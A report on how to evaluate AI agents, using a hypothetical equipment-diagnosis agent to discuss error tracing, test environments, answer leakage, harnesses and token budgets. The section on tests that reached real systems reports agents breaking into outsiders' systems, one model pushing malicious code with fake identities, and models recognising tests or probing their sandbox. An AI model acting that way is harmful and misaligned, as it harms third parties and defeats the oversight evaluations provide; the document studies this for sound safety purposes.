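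On some machines, the agent may also need two corrections. If it misreads a label and would have searched badly anyway, it will reach the right diagnosis only if both errors are fixed. The description also saves the agent the calls it would have used for cropping and enlarging, so part of the 25-point gap may come from having more calls left for the search.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The company can't tell from these comparisons what happened in a particular run. In the pump run, for example, the agent misreads CR-4410 as CR-4470 and wrongly clears the capacitor. If that happens at step 3, by step 80 the agent is reading about bearings and winding resistance. To anyone who starts reading there, the agent will seem to have no sensible plan, although each decision follows reasonably from the wrong number.

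AgentVista's tasks span 25 subdomains, and the hard ones can take more than 25 turns of tool use. Each task took about four hours to build and takes an expert about half an hour to solve. To find out where runs went wrong, Su and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash read the failed runs of four models and label the error in each. For all four models, the most common label was visual misidentification, followed by made-up knowledge. The agents could often zoom in on the right part of a picture, but still failed when that part was blurry or the important detail was subtle.

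The error labels here are a model's judgements, with the problems that model judges have. Removing tools gives more direct evidence. With no tools, Gemini 3 Pro solved 18.2 per cent of the tasks. Image tools alone raised this to 20.1 per cent, search alone to 26.3, and the full set to 27.3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 13.4 per cent without tools and gained nothing from search alone, but image tools alone raised its score to 17.2 per cent, close to the 17.7 it reached with the full set. Gemini seems to have needed more help finding facts, and Claude more help inspecting pictures. The numbers of tasks are small, though, and Gemini's rise from 26.3 to 27.3 per cent comes from only two.

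More recent models still fail mostly on the visual side. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures and attributed 53 per cent to perception, 41 per cent to inferring things the picture doesn't show, and only 5 per cent to reasoning. They counted missing a decisive visual cue, which made up 21 per cent of all failures, as a failure of inference. Counting it as perception instead would raise perception's share to 74 per cent.

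They then put several models into agent harnesses that let them inspect the images repeatedly. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent, and the best combination, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, reached 59.3. Across four pairs of model and harness, failures from missed cues fell from 154 to 110, but failures from mistaking overlap in a flat picture for alignment in real space barely changed, from 102 to 101. Looking again can reveal an overlooked detail, but enlarging a photograph doesn't add information about depth. This comparison is better evidence about causes than the labels alone, because the researchers changed the setup and saw which errors decreased.

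Another option is to score every step. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) scores the individual steps, the reasoning as a whole and the outcome on 828 tasks built around images and video, with 14 tools and an average of about three steps. High marks for the steps didn't guarantee a correct result. Among the models tested, now long superseded, o4-mini gave the most correct final answers, at 45 per cent. GPT-4o was better at referring to the right objects in the image, scoring 0.60 against 0.42, but got only 37 per cent of its answers right. Its most common error was a badly formatted tool request, which accounted for 26 per cent of its errors, compared with 19 per cent for misinterpreting what was in an image.

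For *M³-Bench*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared each agent's tool calls with a reference run that people had checked. The 208 reference runs contained 1,337 calls. A program turned each call into a line of text, measured how similar its meaning was to that of the reference calls for the same tool, and paired off the agent's calls with the reference calls. GPT-5, which had the highest average score, matched 63 per cent of the reference calls, but only 26 per cent of its own calls had a match. It made about 15 calls per task, while the reference runs averaged between six and seven.

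Some of those extra calls were surely wasteful, but others may have been part of a different approach that also worked. When Sun and colleagues grade plans, they don't count a departure from the reference as a logical error if the alternative is feasible and meets the task's constraints.

Zhou and colleagues also replayed every call and sorted it into one of five outcomes: a malformed request, a tool that doesn't exist, invalid inputs, a valid call that found nothing, or a success. This is a good way to find faults in tool use, but it wouldn't catch the misread label. A search for CR-4470 is a valid request that returns a real manual, so the replay would record it as a success.

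To catch that, the evaluator can supply the correct intermediate result. The company copies the run up to step 3, changes CR-4470 to CR-4410, and lets the agent continue. It also restarts the run from the same point without the correction, because the agent might do better the second time anyway. If the corrected runs usually succeed and the uncorrected ones usually fail, the misreading mattered. Doing one rerun with the correction and one without for each of the 28 machines the agent got wrong would take about 11,000 tool calls in total, so the company may prefer to rerun only a sample.

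Even then, the misreading may not be the only cause. A more careful agent would have enlarged the label again at step 40, when the evidence stopped making sense. Correcting the number at step 3 would save the run, and a habit of checking might save it too. Whether the company calls the misreading or the failure to check the cause depends partly on which it can fix.

### Testing planning alone

Sun and colleagues tested planning on its own by having the model choose actions without carrying them out. Their benchmark has 4,209 cases in 22 domains. In some, the model gets a task and a list of tools and must write a complete plan. In others, it gets the record of a partly finished run, including what the tools returned, and must choose the next one, two or three actions. The rest add irrelevant tools, break a tool the model needs, or make the task impossible.

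Producing a complete plan was harder than choosing the next action. GPT-4o produced a correct plan in 19.5 per cent of cases and chose a correct next action in 57.6 per cent. GPT-5 did much better at both, with 74.5 and 77.4 per cent. Both models are out of date, but GPT-5's overall scores hid a weakness with irrelevant tools. Adding these tools cut its success with complete plans from 77.3 to 55.4 per cent but its success with next actions by only 6.7 points, so testing it only one step at a time would have missed most of this effect.

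Sun and colleagues tested whether better plans lead to better results. They had three models draft plans for 400 tasks from two other benchmarks, revise them after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro, and carry out both versions. The revised plans did better in every comparison, but execution improved much less than the plans did. On one benchmark, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that were correct rose from 43 to 83.5 per cent, while its average reward for carrying them out rose from 0.62 to 0.69. Poor planning was evidently one cause of failure, but many failures remained after most of the faulty plans were fixed.

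The company could run a similar test by giving the agent the written descriptions, asking only for a plan, and having a technician grade it. If the plans are good but the agent still fails when it carries them out, the problem is in the search, the tools or how it responds to what it finds.

### Screens and robots

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. OSWorld, a well-known benchmark for such agents, uses multi-step tasks that reflect what real users do, according to Ashraf and colleagues. Here the written description can list the buttons on the screen and their positions. An agent that succeeds with the list and fails with the screenshot has trouble reading the screen. If it names the right button and then clicks beside it, the problem is in the action. Agents may also complete a task without using the graphical interface. If an agent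 can open a command line, it can rename a folder without looking at any icons, so passing that task is poor evidence that it can use a graphical program.

Robots make it even harder to separate seeing from acting. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a head camera. Each model wrote code to move the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs on each of ten household and industrial tasks, then faced unfamiliar layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. With partial credit, it scored 71 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5.

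All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. Every time a model put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

The researchers identified grasping as a persistent problem. Poor vision could still be part of the cause, because picking up a plate requires a much finer sense of distance than walking around a box, and Guo and colleagues found that models misjudge depth. Giving a model the plate's exact coordinates would help to test this. If it still dropped the plate, poor vision would be a less likely explanation.

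The choice of tasks also affects which model looks best. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks on which GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score. The model did very well on tasks that needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements such as inserting tubes into a rack. Specialised robot models had the opposite strengths. If the set had included a couple more tasks that needed precision, one of them might have ranked first.

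A robot may fail because of the controls the model is given, even if the model perceives the scene and plans correctly. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes a test by Robocurve in which GPT-6.2 Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls. With new controls that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

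## Setting up the environment: live tools, leaked answers and realism

The maintenance company has to decide what its equipment agent can access while it works. It could give the agent only stored copies of manuals, parts lists and web pages. Every run would then use the same material, so changes in the web couldn't explain a higher score six months later. But stored copies go out of date, and a search engine that covers only 500 pages is easy to recognise as a fake. The agent will use the live web on the job, but the live web changes between runs, fails at random, may contain the test answers, and lets the agent's actions affect real people.

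### Sealed copies and failing tools

A sealed environment can save a lot of time. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) calculated from published logs that interaction with the environment took about 34 per cent of the total time on WebArena, which simulates websites, and 41 per cent on tau2-bench, where a second language model plays the customer. Their benchmark keeps everything in static files, so it doesn't depend on a website or server that could go down. The agent gets a partly filled timetable, menu or shopping plan and fills the gaps by looking up items that fit the constraints.

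They then made tools fail on purpose for one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, by randomly rejecting 0, 10 or 30 per cent of its calls on the course-scheduling tasks. Scores were noticeably lower at 10 per cent across all levels of length and difficulty, and lower still at 30 per cent. They fell most on long and difficult tasks. Yang and colleagues give no overall figure for the drop, and each of their 54 tasks had a different combination of length and difficulty, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

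Even if only one tool call in 100 fails, 87 per cent of runs with 200 calls will contain at least one failure. Failed calls also count towards a run's call limit. An agent that needs 200 successful calls must make about 222 if 10 per cent of them fail, and about 286 if 30 per cent do. With a limit of 250 calls, an equally able agent would usually finish at the lower failure rate and run out of calls at the higher one.

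Random rejections are easier to handle than many real faults, because the agent can usually try again. At a 10 per cent failure rate, three attempts in a row all fail only once in 1,000 times. But if a manufacturer's website is down for an hour, every retry in that hour fails and the agent has to look for the manual elsewhere. A fault can also go unnoticed, as when a site wrongly returns an empty results page and the agent concludes that no manual exists.

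One compromise is to record the live web. The harness saves every page that an agent opens and supplies the saved copy when an agent requests it in a later run. This works until an agent makes a search that no earlier agent made. The harness must then either fetch the results live, which gives that agent newer material than the others had, or return nothing, which penalises it for trying something new.

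### Answers on the web

An agent that can search may find the answers to the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. In the mildest, the search results include a site that hosts the benchmark or similar exam questions. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or source but not the answer. In the most serious, the page also contains the answer.

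They looked for these leaks in six sets of medical questions, mainly using the open-source agent Tongyi DeepResearch. One program compared the addresses in the search results with a list of suspicious sites. Another measured the longest stretch of text that each opened page shared with the question, and a model judge decided whether the page gave away the answer. On one benchmark where people had also labelled the leaks, the judge found 83 per cent of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

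The agent opened a page with the answer for about 1 per cent of MedXpertQA questions and about 24 per cent of MedMCQA questions. MedMCQA is an older set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites and forums have copied such questions widely. The agent got about 95 per cent of the leaked MedMCQA questions right.

The leaked answers account for only about 2.5 points of the system's overall score of 87.3 per cent. This estimate assumes that, without the leaks, the system would still have answered 84 per cent of the affected questions correctly, as it did on MedMCQA questions where it had come across only a suspicious web address.

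Wang and colleagues estimate that leaked answers inflated the agent's score by up to 4 per cent on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general benchmark. This figure seems to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions, 24.8 per cent, with its score on the 77 that showed no sign of leakage, 20.8 per cent. But the agent opened a page containing the answer for only three questions, which can account for at most 2 percentage points of the gap. The rest may be because the 72 excluded questions were easier.

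Commercial agents find leaked answers too. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from the MedQA benchmark. It scored 99 per cent with search and 97 per cent without, so the leaks can't have helped much. Another agent, Valyu, opened no such pages, probably because it seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. But on a different benchmark, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78 per cent. Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't prevent leaks if the questions came from those sources.

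Developers' own checks can miss leaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require an agent to search the web. A month after publishing the card, Anthropic ran an improved detection program and corrected two scores. In the setting where several copies of the model worked together, the program flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic reran those questions with the leaking pages blocked, and the model still got eight right. In the best single-agent setting, the program flagged three answers that the original check had missed, and Anthropic marked them wrong. Each correction lowered the score by 0.24 points, to 86.57 per cent for the multi-agent setting and 83.73 per cent for the single-agent one.

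Rerunning the questions is fairer than marking the answers wrong. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the model would have lost credit for eight questions it could solve without the leak.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic set both the search tool and the page reader to block sites known to leak answers. Another model then reviewed every transcript for leaked answers, people checked the ones it flagged, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. A later check found three more cases.

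The maintenance company must also decide what counts as a leak. A manual that lists the correct capacitor value is legitimate evidence, while a post by the technician who repaired this very pump gives away the answer. A forum thread about the same model of pump with the same hum falls in between. A good technician would use it, and the company may want its agent to do the same. The company should set the rule before it sees which agent benefits.

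### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic and AISI each reported cybersecurity tests in which agents had acted against outsiders. In these tests, an agent had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and the evaluators had switched off the models' usual safeguards against cyber misuse. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's agents had internet access because of a misconfiguration, while AISI had provided access on purpose.

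Anthropic found four incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems during test runs. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and then found the fourth in transcripts that this review had missed. In its fuller analysis in September, Anthropic says that it went on to scan about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

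Other set-up mistakes contributed. The instructions didn't state which systems the agents were allowed to attack. In one incident, a real company had almost the same name as the fictional target. In another, the agent accidentally made its task impossible and tried to stop, but a fault in the harness blocked the stop command. The agent tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into a third party's system.

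Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. Isolating the network would probably have prevented the incidents, but it wouldn't have changed how the models behave.

In AISI's July incident, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting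 real-world harm.

AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, so the task appeared unsolvable to the agent unless it went out of bounds. This may have led it to look elsewhere, but it also went out of bounds in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity only after it had begun, because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the test.

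The open internet also let one run affect another. AISI found that an agent had left public messages, accounts and files that later agents discovered and used, so those runs were not independent attempts. The same could happen to the maintenance company without any misbehaviour. If the equipment agent posts a question on a repair forum during its first run, it may find a helpful reply during its second.

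A set-up error can also change what a score means without affecting anyone outside the test. For example, if an agent is mistakenly given extra starting access to a simulated network and completes the attack, it has shown that it can succeed from that point, but not that it could have gained the access by itself.

### When an agent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use, which is one reason to make test environments realistic. An agent that works out which benchmark it is taking can also look for leaked answers to it.

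In a long run, each tool result may contain another clue. The equipment agent might notice that a manufacturer has no website, or that every page in its search results dates from the same week. If each call has even a 1 per cent chance of containing a giveaway, the agent will probably have encountered at least one by call 200. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw had learned about the institute from inside one of its sandboxes, despite initial countermeasures. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

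An agent with more evidence can still reach the wrong conclusion about whether its environment is real. After Mythos 5's incident, Anthropic showed individual tool results from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier steps. These copies were much more likely to treat the results as evidence of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run, when it kept calling the internet a simulation. An evaluator who checks only whether each page looks realistic can therefore misjudge what the agent will believe after 200 tool calls.

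Some evidence suggests that evaluation awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic recorded Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and one not. It subtracted one recording from the other to find a pattern associated with being tested, then suppressed that pattern while the model worked. One of the four versions Anthropic tried moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, especially going along with harmful requests. The other three had much smaller effects, as did random patterns used as a control. Suppression had only limited effects on the other evaluations, which covered sabotage, blackmail, deception, flattery and knowledge of biology.

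The model may therefore behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic also suggests an alternative explanation, that checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. In that case, the suppression removed a defence that the model would still have in real use.

Replays of the 2026 incidents are evidence on the other side. In a replay, researchers restart a run partway through with something changed, as in the pump rerun with the corrected part number. Anthropic replayed the run in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company whose name resembled its target's. The model had already recognised that the company was real.

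| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note in the instructions that access was prohibited | 0% |

Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but a lack of permission did. After the notice on the system, nearly all the remaining actions only read information. Clearer signs that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't much change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its beliefs about the setting had some effect.

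AISI's replay of its own incident gave a similar result. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of the run so far, then either let it continue or asked whether an attack would be harmful. The attack rate didn't fall when they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model describes the setting as simulated in its reasoning, though how far to trust that reasoning is a separate problem.

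Newer models do better, but it is hard to tell why. In Anthropic's simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have held back if they had thought real people were at risk. They might also have behaved well in the other 70 per cent of runs partly because they suspected a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the improvement comes from training or from the models recognising the evaluation. More simulations of this kind won't settle the question, because models can recognise those too.

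A replay is also limited evidence about models other than the one that produced the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted AISI's incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. But the other models were continuing a plan that Mythos 5 had made. If they had started from the beginning, they might never have reached that point, or might have reached something worse.

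Evaluators can measure how realistic a setting is by testing whether models can tell its runs apart from real deployment data. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a harness for which none of the tested models could do this reliably. This is a useful target, though a model that fails to tell the transcripts apart may still detect signs of a test in the middle of a task. The maintenance company can make its setting much more realistic by using unedited photographs from its job records, including those with poor lighting or a technician's thumb in the frame. It should also rename any file whose name gives away the fault, such as "failed_capacitor.jpg".

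A test environment can be realistic without unrestricted access to the real world. AISI (2026) says that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI no longer grants open internet access by default in its cyber tests, and is building finer network controls that should keep the tests realistic.

### Checks before a run

A full pass through the 40 machines is expensive, so it makes sense to look for faults first.

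**Network limits.** The company starts by blocking all outside access, then allows only what the task needs. The equipment agent needs to read web pages, but not to post messages, send email or place orders. Someone then tests these limits from inside the environment, including less obvious ways out, because telling the agent that it has no internet access doesn't block that access. The instructions should also state what is off limits, and a person or program should watch the runs live and be able to stop them.

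In a dry run, the agent tries two or three machines, and someone reads the complete transcripts. This shows whether the photographs arrive, the cropping tool works and the harness saves every tool result. The company should also check that the agent can give up and end a run.

**Known-answer tasks.** A technician diagnoses a few of the machines by the intended route, using only the agent's tools. If the technician can't open the manual either, a failed run is not evidence about the agent's ability. AISI has added similar checks since its incident. The company could also include a machine with an unusual fault and give the agent no photographs of it. If the agent names the fault anyway, the answer has probably leaked.

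The harness records the time and cause of every failed tool call. Before seeing any scores, the company sets a limit on the number of failures in a valid run. It repeats every run that exceeds the limit, including the successful ones, because repeating only the unsuccessful runs would inflate the score. For example, if an agent has a 30 per cent chance of solving each machine, a second try after every unsuccessful run would raise its success rate to 51 per cent.

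Before the test, someone searches the web for the photographs and the wording of each technician's finding, and blocks any page that gives away the diagnosis. Afterwards, a program looks for the same wording in the pages the agent opened. The harness must save the text of those pages as well as their addresses, because a page may change before the check. If a leak turns up, the company blocks the page and repeats the test for that machine.

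## Choosing the harness and the compute budget

An agent's score depends on the model, the harness and the compute budget, and changing only the harness can nearly double it. In late 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in shared harnesses, ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents have to reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. The model scored 42 per cent in the team's own harness, CORE-Agent. Within about a week, Nicholas Carlini showed the team that it scored 78 per cent in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* also gives results for three other models.

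| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scores lower than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, but nearly twice as high in Claude Code. Each score comes from one run of 45 tasks, so the 9-point gap for Opus 4.1 is four tasks and could be chance, but the 36-point gap for Opus 4.5 almost certainly isn't. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard's results page, also lists a lower cost for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code ($87) than in CORE-Agent ($153 to $169).

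The team isn't sure why this happened. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder a stronger one. The team had assumed one harness could serve every model and is now reconsidering.

### How much the harness matters

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the leaderboard's first large comparison, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. The scores are now out of date, but the paper also reports how the harnesses differed. On web tasks, Claude models did better in a harness that controls the browser through software, while OpenAI's did better in one that works from screenshots. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons, though they usually cost more. A harness's instructions can also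 conflict with the benchmark's. In one case, the benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the harness's were to answer anyway and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation where the scorer expected a blank.

Public leaderboards also suggest that the harness has a large effect, but they don't isolate it well. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that scores for the same model on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, typically differed by 15.6 points between harnesses. Teams with better harnesses may also have worked harder on everything else, and even repeat entries with the same harness and model differed by about 5 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the harness setting, and GPT-4o's score rose from 40 to 67 per cent. However, the test used 15 tasks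 with one run each, so this is a difference of four tasks.

Other tests found that the harness made almost no difference. METR (2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct, a very simple harness in which the agent acts, sees the result and repeats. Both ran Opus 4.5, which had done much better in Claude Code on CORE-Bench. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. OpenAI's Codex harness did no better with GPT-5 than METR's own harness. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Claude Code's success on CORE-Bench may therefore owe a lot to how badly CORE-Agent suited Opus 4.5.

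A harness can change how many tokens a model uses even where it barely changes the score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three harnesses. The choice of harness explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7 per cent for the model and 32 per cent for the task. The model Inkling was an exception, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. Token use varied more widely for Kimi K3, which used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 1.3 million in another.

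Current systems also show the effect. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents on 101 tasks that involved building financial spreadsheets, and found that the harness seemed to affect the quality of the finished workbook substantially. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8 per cent (16 spreadsheets) in Codex and 7.9 per cent (8 spreadsheets) in ChatGPT.

How much a harness can change the ranking of models depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings matched across harnesses, with higher scores meaning a closer match. Scores ranged from 0.15 on the website tasks to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The paper recommends using several harnesses to judge a model, but treating the harness as part of the system when people will use the two together. If the maintenance company intends to buy a finished product, it should test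 that product. To learn what the underlying model could do, it has to try several harnesses, because a poor result in one may reflect poor elicitation.

### Tools, memory and instructions

Tools can improve an agent's results a lot on some tasks and only a little on others. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, found that accuracy on one family of questions rose from near zero to about two-thirds when models could use tools. Most models also improved greatly when the message limit rose from 15 to 50.

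Memory matters because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. At each step, the harness usually resends the whole record of the run. If every call adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 200,000 tokens at call 200 and about 20 million across all 200 calls. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would stop this run at about call 70.

To save space, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used it whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. In the same example, a 5,000-token summary at that point would cut the total from 20 million tokens to about 11 million. But if the summary omits the part number the agent read at call 3, the agent has to look at the photograph again or continue without the number.

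What the instructions contain can matter more than any of this. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks and a collection of specialist models that they could use. They varied five things:

- how much the agent knew about the right specialist model and how to run it
- whether the agent wrote out its reasoning and kept it
- how firmly the prompt told the agent to check its work
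- whether it had 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- which of three sizes of language model it used

They ran all 432 combinations five times on each task, which made 8,640 runs. For three tasks, they measured how much of the gap between the language model alone and the specialist the agent had closed:

*G* = (*S* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*)

Here *S* is the agent's score, *B* is the language model's score without tools and *R* is the specialist's score. On a DNA sequence classification task, *B* was −0.03 and *R* was 0.746, so an agent that scored 0.625 closed 84 per cent of the gap between *B* and *R*.

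Information had the largest effect on all three tasks, ahead of time and model size. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the fullest level of information was a recipe for the task, while the time limit only varied fourfold. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, time had the largest effect. More time helped only some agents. With the small and medium models, more runs finished but their average score fell, perhaps because the agents spent longer on a bad approach. About 54 per cent of the variation in scores among serious attempts came from repeating the same set-up, so a single run of each harness is weak evidence of which is better.

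Telling agents to check their work, even with the strictest wording, raised the share of runs that checked the answer against some reference only from 19 to 22 per cent. Giving the agents a tool that compared their work with the correct solution roughly tripled the share. The equipment agent won't have a tool like that on the job, but the company could give it a weaker one, such as a program that checks whether a part number exists in the parts list.

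### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before each step, and a higher setting doesn't reliably help. Kapoor and colleagues found equal or lower accuracy at higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons. They tested models from 2025, and for Anthropic's models "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that raising the effort in two newer agents clearly increased the tokens they used but improved only some measures of quality.

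Under a fixed total budget, a higher effort setting also allows fewer tool calls, because the agent uses more tokens thinking before each one. It might reason carefully about the wrong manual and then have no tokens left to look for the right one. An evaluator needs to report the effort setting and the total budget separately.

### AISI's test of larger budgets

AISI studied the total token budget by giving agents far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. They also used AISI's results for a partly different set of models on two cybersecurity tests. On the public benchmarks, the agents could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs the harness reported whether each answer was correct. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right.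 This scoring is generous because a user wouldn't know which answer to trust.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
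| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a smaller budget and reports that software performance rose by about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 problems.

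HealthBench is the clearest example of extra compute not helping. Every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing. McFadyen and colleagues say there could be other explanations, including a harness that didn't suit the task and a model judge that didn't score better answers higher.

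On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, each of which tests a particular hacking skill, agents' success rate kept rising with the token budget. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. An average run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60.

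The budget had an even larger effect on time horizons. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the 80 per cent horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9.

The 14-hour estimate is rough. It appears to extend beyond anything AISI tested, since AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 12 hours as the length of the longest task in the cyber suite. The post also explains that AISI has kept the 2.5-million limit for tracking progress over time because, without it, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but results under it understate what each model can do.

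A larger token budget doesn't always lengthen a model's time horizon. When METR raised the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, barely changed.

### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. The number of tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so an agent needs roughly 4 to 8 times as many tokens for a task that takes people eight times longer.

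Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens for a task that takes a human one hour. If token use grows in proportion to human time, a limit of 2.5 million tokens stops the agent on tasks longer than 2.5 hours. If it grows as human time to the power of 0.7, the cutoff is about 3.7 hours. The limit doesn't affect shorter tasks, but the agent fails longer ones however capable it is, so its results look just like those of an agent that can't handle long tasks. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

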